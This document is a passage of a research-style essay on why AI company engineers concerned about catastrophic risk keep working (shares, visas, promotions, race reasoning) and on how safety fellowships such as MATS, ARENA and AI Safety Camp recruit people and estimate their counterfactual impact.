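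Vested shares have the opposite effect, provided their owner can sell them. In June, Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. That averages about $870,000 for each of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn, although early employees surely got far more and recent recruits little or nothing. In August, OpenAI spent about $7 billion more buying shares from current and former staff, according to 赵 in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg.

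Anthropic then sold shares to the public late in the year. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected the sale to make many of its staff millionaires, "if not billionaires". The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company had earlier considered unusually long lockups, periods after a listing when existing shareholders cannot sell. A lockup gives employees a reason to care about the share price for longer, but those who resign during it normally keep their vested shares.

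Employees who wait for their shares to make them rich also take a financial risk. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points out that shares in the chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on to them.

### Visas and the job market

An engineer on an H-1B visa who quits risks having to leave the country as well as losing her income. One of Widder's interviewees said that Indian colleagues on these visas had very little time to find another job before they had to leave, so they took whatever was available. He said he would only quit with a new job already arranged. About 40% of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born abroad, according to Miklian and Hoelscher, but many of them are surely citizens or permanent residents. Nobody seems to have published the share of frontier companies'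 staff who depend on a visa. A top researcher could presumably find another sponsor quickly, though perhaps only at another AI company.

The job market for ordinary engineers has changed since Widder and colleagues collected their data. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (May 2022), Widder told worried engineers that they could find work elsewhere with little or no gap in employment or cut in pay. One of his interviewees thought this gave programmers a special duty to be difficult about ethics, since every developer he knew had kept working through the 2008 financial crash. By 2025, some of the organisers Sum and colleagues interviewed had been out of work for more than a year. In 2026, the founder quoted by IT Brew described a growing fear of never finding another job.

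Layoffs can keep the remaining employees from speaking up, even if their own jobs are safe. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), a researcher at a technology company said that earlier cuts to AI ethics staff had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harms. Frontier companies have been competing for researchers rather than laying them off, so this pressure is probably weaker there for now. It could grow if AI takes over more of the work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, and six worried about people losing their jobs or their relevance. One professor expected companies to need fewer researchers.

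### Promotions and launch dates

Raising a safety concern can hurt an engineer's chances of promotion long before it puts her job at risk. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that rewards at work were "very tied to shipping stuff", so anyone who delayed a product for safety reasons also held back colleagues' careers. Ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues described the same conflict. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but they had a launch date to meet. They often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changing it would delay the launch. They were much more receptive to advice that came early.

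Numerical targets made things worse. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company said his team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because of repeated reorganisations, each of which could break up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

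People worried about extinction face a harder version of the intern's problem, because they have to justify a delay with a calculable cost by pointing to a disaster that has never happened. Frontier AI companies are also under intense commercial pressure. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that holding a model back "is expensive", because AI companies have to show investors growing revenue and raise another $20 billion every year. One newspaper report claims that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings about loosely supervised tests to avoid delaying releases. This suggests that launch dates do compete with preventing catastrophes, although it is a single report rather than a study.

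Managers can change these incentives. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, people whose leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report each of eight precautions, such as auditing a tool or testing it for bias. The largest effect was for a written policy on generative AI, which was associated with 14.44 times the odds of adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Smith and colleagues describe such testing as about 14 times more likely with a policy, which overstates the result because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, multiplying the odds by 14.44 would raise the share to 43%, which is nearly nine times as many.

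Even the corrected figure is only a correlation between two answers from the same person, and a company that already tests its systems may be more likely to write a policy. The study also gives delaying a product as an example of an action that needs the organisation's support, but the survey's eight precautions did not include delay. The study therefore has no figure for the precaution that matters most to people who want slower development.

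### Somebody else's job

A worried employee may do nothing because she assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem. Smith and colleagues found this especially among product managers in large organisations. One said of a tool his company was using, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Engineers and designers tend to think that product managers make the ethical decisions, while product managers expect their own superiors to make them. A problem can therefore go unexamined even when everyone involved is conscientious.

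A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because launches were reviewed and the company was well managed. Outside researchers had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. Academic computer scientists interviewed for *That's important, but* (2023) similarly relied on other people, or on their university's ethics review, to consider harmful consequences. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, reports that its interviewees had some authority to intervene but often did not notice how many ethical decisions they were making.

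Relying on specialists is usually sensible. An engineer who speeds up training cannot also check whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, and frontier companies employ people to do that. But she should ask whether those people can stop a release. Green (2021) notes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that company ethics boards have generally lacked the authority to veto projects. If a safety team can only advise, its existence may reassure engineers more than it should.

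*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every organisation building or using frontier AI publicly name who can stop a system and which person is responsible for the decision to go ahead. It compares this to a rocket launch, where any one station can halt the countdown without winning an argument. None of the workplace studies tested such a rule, but with one in place an engineer could at least find out whether anyone is handling the problem.

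### The less careful rival

The belief that someone else would build it anyway can mean either that the company would replace the engineer or that a rival would build it if the company didn't.

Widder and colleagues have evidence on whether one engineer's refusal or departure makes a difference. One engineer who turned down a contract on ethical grounds saw the company hire someone else, and thought he might have done more good by taking the work and doing it badly. But two others believed that their departures had ended or probably ended a project, in one case because nobody else on the team could write software well enough. An individual can therefore matter a great deal on a small project, but this is much less likely on a frontier model that hundreds of people work on.

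The second version is common at the top of the industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk joined the race believing it would go ahead without him. According to Jacob Coxon, staff at Anthropic thought that no rival would be as responsible. Politicians have accepted similar reasoning. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings, found that Sam Altman took AI's arrival for granted in his testimony, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that pausing it was unfeasible. It is unknown how many ordinary engineers believe this, or whether it changes what they do.

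Whether the argument is right depends on facts that the people who use it rarely state. Suppose an engineer thinks that advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if her company builds it first and an 8% chance if a rival does, and that each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 6.5%. If her work raises her company's chance of winning to 51%, the risk falls to 6.47%. But if her work also speeds up the race, and the lost time for safety research adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk from either company, the total rises to 6.52%, and the world would be slightly safer without her work. The argument therefore depends on whether her effect on who wins outweighs her effect on how soon someone wins, and she is badly placed to judge either.

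Philosophers have objected that such reasoning is self-fulfilling. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat simulated human minds for fear of falling behind. The companies create the competition they fear by all acting on that fear, and it would weaken if they all ignored it. The objection holds for the industry as a whole but gives little guidance to a single engineer, whose rivals will not stop just because she does. It therefore supports an agreement between companies more than it supports resigning.

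*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that calling AI inevitable protects its makers from being held responsible. An engineer could sincerely believe that AI is inevitable and still find the belief suspiciously convenient, since it gives her a reason to keep a very well-paid job.

### What makes it easier to act

Colleagues can make it easier to voice a concern. One of Widder's interviewees used the staff directory to find people who cared about the same issues and started a discussion group with them. Others who were alone with a concern described anxiety and depression, and one was so upset about what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. But several engineers found it harder to object because their boss was friendly, and one found it easier after remote work had weakened his ties to his manager.

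Belfield thought that a strong shared culture helped AI researchers to act together. Widder and colleagues dispute this, because none of their participants who worked on AI saw themselves as organised or as part of a wider AI community. But hardly any of them worked at a leading AI company, so they may have been outside the group Belfield was describing. Staff at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that their leaders brought up extreme risks themselves. That matters because, according to a product manager in the study by Smith and colleagues, when leaders take responsibility seriously, it "frees everyone else" to mention what worries them.

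A company's mission can also help worried employees, who can quote it to their managers. One engineer in Widder's study quoted his organisation's code of ethics when he tried to have a project shut down. But a mission can make criticism feel disloyal. A researcher interviewed for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* felt pressure to keep signalling that the work fitted the company's mission, and thought colleagues saw their own work through "rose-tinted glasses". This could be a particular problem at a company whose mission is safety, where an objection to building the next model may sound like an objection to the mission itself.

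Members of safety teams are employed to raise concerns, but they still take a personal risk when they do. Ali and colleagues interviewed an ethics specialist who left his company because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. A formal right to refuse work spreads this burden across more employees. One respondent in Widder's survey worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects, and DeepMind's staff have demanded a similar right.

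### Staying because the work seems good

Many people may stay in their jobs because they think they are doing good. The explanations above all assume instead that people would act if something were not stopping them. In the survey by Miklian and Hoelscher, only 11% of developers at large companies believed that their product was having a net negative effect on society, compared with 38% at small startups. Staff at large companies may be more guarded, but a great many of them would have to be hiding their opinions out of fear to overturn that result. Most of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were optimistic about their field too. One interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people think about AI, went further, saying that the most ethical thing humanity could do was to perpetuate sentient intelligence.

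Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, or thinks that she personally makes it safer, can worry about catastrophe and still go to work with a clear conscience. Telling her that her shares have biased her would be insulting and might be wrong, but they may have done so, since people can talk themselves into whatever they need to believe. An engineer in Widder's study admitted that when you have dependants to support, you can be "able to talk yourself into" thinking you have no choice.

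Anthropic's listing offers an unusual chance to test whether worried employees stay for the money or because they believe in the work. As employees become free to sell their shares, many will no longer need their salaries. If money was keeping worried employees in place, more of them should leave or speak out than before, and those with large fortunes should do so more often than equally worried colleagues who joined too late to get rich. If they stay and keep building, belief in the work becomes the likelier explanation, along with status and the pleasure of an interesting job. Researchers would need to survey employees privately about their worries before they can sell, because rich employees also leave to retire or start companies.

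## Recruiting engineers into safety work

Engineers who decide to stop making AI more powerful need other jobs, and since about 2021 a growing number of courses, fellowships, advisers and grant-makers have tried to move them into AI safety. Their organisers count applicants and the jobs participants later take, so they can show that people changed their work as well as their opinions. But most of the people they help were already worried about AI when they applied.

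### Ways in

Introductory courses reach the most people. BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups in Cambridge, says it has trained over 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. People who want to do technical work may then take a course such as ARENA, which brings about 30 participants to London for five weeks. Participants build a language model from scratch, train agents with reinforcement learning and learn to test what models can do.

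Mentored fellowships are closer to apprenticeships. MATS (2026), one of the largest, reports receiving about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and making about 120 offers. Each fellow spends around 12 weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

Arkose no longer offers one-to-one advice calls, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours still offers free ones. In *What should you do next?*, it warns OpenAI staff that their rare expertise and influence "may disappear soon". It cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Her career is one example of what a former employee can do, and it does not show whether the advice works.

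Grants support people while they retrain. Holton and Yagudin, of the research firm Arb, calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for learning new skills averaged $53,000 a year.

AI companies also hire directly. In January 2026 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. But outsiders mostly compete for research jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier companies have separate engineering jobs for building safety methods into their products. The companies fill these jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A transfer may therefore be the quickest way into safety for someone who works at a frontier company, and it would not appear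 in any course's or fellowship's figures.

### What graduates would have done anyway

Organisers usually report how many of their graduates work on safety, which is different from how many do so because of the programme. Suppose that 60 of 100 graduates take safety jobs and that 40 of them would have done so anyway. The programme would have led 20 people into safety work, a third of the reported number.

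Even the figure of 20 needs adjusting. If employers would otherwise have filled half of those jobs with equally good applicants, the field gained only 10 people. But the programme may also have helped the other 40. If each of them started six months sooner, that adds 20 years of work in total.

A programme can easily count the 60 but has to estimate the 40. The organisers of a 2022 alignment course, a forerunner of BlueDot's current courses, made their estimate by comparing what people wrote in their applications with what they were doing two years later. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, commissioned Arb to estimate the camp's effect.

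| Programme | Applied | Took part | Later work | How organisers or evaluators tracked it | Estimated number moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 342 offered places | 123 in safety, up from 18 | Online profiles and a survey in 2024 | About 20 |
| AI Safety Camp, three rounds | Not reported | 101 | 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time | Publication records | 8 |
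| MATS | About 2,200 for summer 2026 | About 120 offers for summer 2026 | 80% of pre-2025 alumni in safety or security | MATS's own count | None published |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 27 | 6 had safety jobs arranged | Survey on the last day | None published |

Over a third of the people on the 2022 course were working on safety two years later, but the organisers credit the course with bringing only about 6% into the field. Of the 105 who had entered it, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in safety. The organisers believe most of the other 20 would not have entered without the course. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of those 20. The count of 20 could be too low, because some of the 85 might have given up without help, or too high, because ChatGPT came out that November and probably drew some people into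 the field by itself.

The figures for AI Safety Camp vary even more. Holton and Yagudin surveyed former participants, and 17 of the 24 who replied (71%) worked on AI safety, at least as a side project. Among the 101 people in the table, they found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety for the first time. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight (8%) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. An organiser could truthfully advertise either percentage, but the lower one is more useful because it estimates the camp's effect. It depends, however, on the evaluators' judgement of each career, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. On their middle estimates, the camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher.

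MATS has better data on where its alumni work than on how much it influenced them. It reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security and that 10% helped found organisations in the field. A 2025 alumni survey drew 123 replies, and MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its effect because successful alumni are more likely to answer. Respondents most often credited the programme with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). Much of the programme's value therefore seems to lie in helping people who already want to work on safety get hired.

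MATS could estimate the missing 40 fairly easily. It put about 63 applicants for summer 2026 on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, the information in fellows' applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are therefore probably quite similar, and MATS could compare what the two groups are doing in two years. Some of those who missed out will join other fellowships, so the comparison would show how much more MATS helps than the next-best option, rather than how much it helps compared with no support.

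The ARENA results show why the timing of a job offer matters. Six of the 26 people who finished the course had full-time safety jobs to go to, but all six had received their offers before it began. Others may still benefit, since six more were being considered for jobs, and two of these opportunities came directly from attending the course. Participants' average confidence that technical safety work was the right career for them also rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

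The skills ARENA teaches are also useful for capabilities work, so it selects people who seem likely to choose safety. This makes it less likely to train engineers for AI companies' capabilities teams, but it also means that someone else has usually persuaded the participants already. Of the 26 who finished in 2026, eight came from safety work or fellowships, and only one was working as a software engineer when the course began. Earlier cohorts included more mid-career engineers.

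### How many people work on AI safety

About 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. This counts staff at organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute a lot to it, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total grew by about 40% a year and the technical part by 26%. If growth continued at 40% a year, the total would have reached about 1,500 by September 2026.

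These numbers are rough. They leave out many university researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations, and several Chinese groups. They include only 40 technical staff at Anthropic, which would soon be out of date if the alignment science team really is tripling every year. There is also some overcounting, because the underlying list includes the non-profit Apart Research twice and counts 25 people at a Cambridge institute where perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

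No count of capabilities workers uses the same definition as the 1,100 figure. LinkedIn lists roughly 26,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the large ratio between the two numbers means very little, because many of those employees work on neither capabilities nor safety and some are on safety teams.

Conference papers allow a fairer comparison because the same method can classify all of them. An AI model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences using its title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 (nine papers), 1.5% in 2023, and 8.3% (999 papers) at the two conferences that had chosen their 2026 papers.

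Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organisations in the headcount. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, although the search missed some links. This may be the best evidence that ordinary AI researchers are taking up the subject without going through a safety programme. It is weaker evidence that they fear a catastrophe, because the category includes methods for making models follow instructions, which any company selling AI products would want. Researchers can also relabel their existing work, as Marius Hobbhahn saw doctoral students do. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 were mainly about AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

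### What interested researchers lack

When Vael Gates asked 55 AI researchers about working on alignment, 13 were open to it. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates concluded that researchers want concrete projects close to their current work rather than general philosophical arguments. The researchers may have thought they were being asked whether they could fit an alignment project into their existing research, not whether they would start again in a new field. Some of those who said no wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, and there are many more of these now than in 2022.

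Engineers can get the knowledge from courses and a research question from mentors, but paid positions are harder to provide. Technical fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the entire field a year earlier. Some of these programmes are short, and some people attend more than one, but the field clearly cannot employ all the graduates. In an earlier MATS survey, 49% of the 72 alumni who replied had a job or internship in the field, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

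The shortage persists even where employers have money. The hiring managers MATS interviewed said they lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers. They therefore preferred people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. Kidd said that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

AI is making it harder still for beginners. Hiring managers said that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. They expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. This should favour experienced engineers from technology companies, but the fellowships are a poor fit for many of them. Applicants to MATS usually need some research to show, the median fellow is 27, and an engineer with a mortgage may not be able to live on $5,000 a month.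 Skill at programming is not enough either. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test helped predict who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterwards. (Only people who got in received ratings, so their scores may have been too similar to reveal much.)

At this stage, a lack of persuasion does not seem to be limiting recruitment. About 2,080 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 did not get an offer. Many were presumably unsuitable or applied elsewhere, but they were already willing to give up a summer for the subject. An experienced researcher who agreed to supervise five of them might add more to the field than a campaign that convinced another 500 people to apply.

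### Whether to join a frontier company

People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to work for the companies they think are creating that risk. Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could make its rivals safer, and many newcomers to safety work face a smaller version of the founders' choice when they decide whether to join an AI company.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours gives a qualified yes for some jobs. It recommends considering roles in safety research, information security and policies for releasing models, because a company's staff have better access to its strongest models, computing power and decision-makers. It also thinks a responsible company could set an example for others, so helping such a company succeed might be worthwhile even in an ordinary job. Koehler (2024) announced a revised version and explained that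 events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about working at these companies.

Its main concern is that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous AI. It advises against work that mainly does this, with some exceptions. In 2024 it said that enlarging models sped up progress most, and that refining a finished model or building applications with it mattered less. That distinction is weaker now that Claude does so much of Anthropic's programming, because an engineer who makes Claude better at programming also speeds up work on its successor.

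Safety research can have the same effect. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made language models useful enough to become popular products. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was undecided whether this technique had sped up AI unnecessarily, though he thought somebody else would soon have developed it. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges sharp disagreement about which research does.

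Access to models is also a weaker reason to join an AI company than it once was. Kidd said that researchers outside the companies do excellent work on how models function internally, using freely available models about as capable as the best earlier ones. But he thought that research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one requires increasingly capable systems. How much this reason matters to an engineer therefore depends on whether her project needs a company's newest model.

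The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a harder line against safety jobs at AI companies. It argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that secrecy agreements could keep any useful discovery inside the company. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has conceded that his own company lacks such a plan. The argument about one more researcher is weaker, because it applies equally to safety jobs outside the companies. Secrecy is a better reason to work elsewhere, though how much it matters depends on how much a particular team is allowed to publish.

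New employees' loyalties may also change. Some people warned 80,000 Hours that colleagues could lead a recruit to take the risks less seriously, for reasons she would not have accepted before joining. Owning shares in the company can make a government or an independent evaluator reluctant to hire her later. There is little evidence about how often recruits' views change. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are the most worried suggests that people can stay concerned for years, but it does not show that their concerns affect what they build.

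A respected safety researcher can also lend credibility to a company that has not earned it. The Superalignment team may have done this for OpenAI until the team's leaders left. Anyone considering a similar job could ask what the company has promised their team, and whether they would be free to say publicly that it had broken a promise.

A more measurable worry is that safety programmes train people who then build more powerful AI. One of the 72 alumni in the earlier MATS survey worked on capabilities, but more than half of those invited did not reply, and people who had left safety work had less reason to reply. A review of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes found about 30 at frontier companies who were not on explicit safety teams. The reviewer worked quickly, relying on AI tools and personal judgement, and did not establish how many of the 30 worked on capabilities. Some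 of the nine programmes also train policy researchers or journalists, so the share of fellows in such roles could be higher among engineers.

Capabilities jobs need the same counterfactual test as safety jobs. Suppose that five of the 100 graduates in the invented example go into capabilities work, and that one would have done so anyway. The programme has then added four people to capabilities and 20 to safety. Even though it added more people to safety, it would do net harm if each of the four sped up dangerous AI by more than five safety researchers could compensate for.

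80,000 Hours responds to the argument that a company will simply hire someone else by saying that a job offer is evidence that the company expects you to do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better would cause more harm. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies cannot easily find enough good people.

By the same reasoning, a capabilities engineer who transfers to her company's safety team may do more good than a student who joins it, because she also stops doing work she thinks is dangerous. The company may replace her, but probably with someone slightly worse or after a delay. Recruiters could look for people like her among the more than 1,000 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement. They would also have to persuade her manager, since she cannot transfer without the company's approval.
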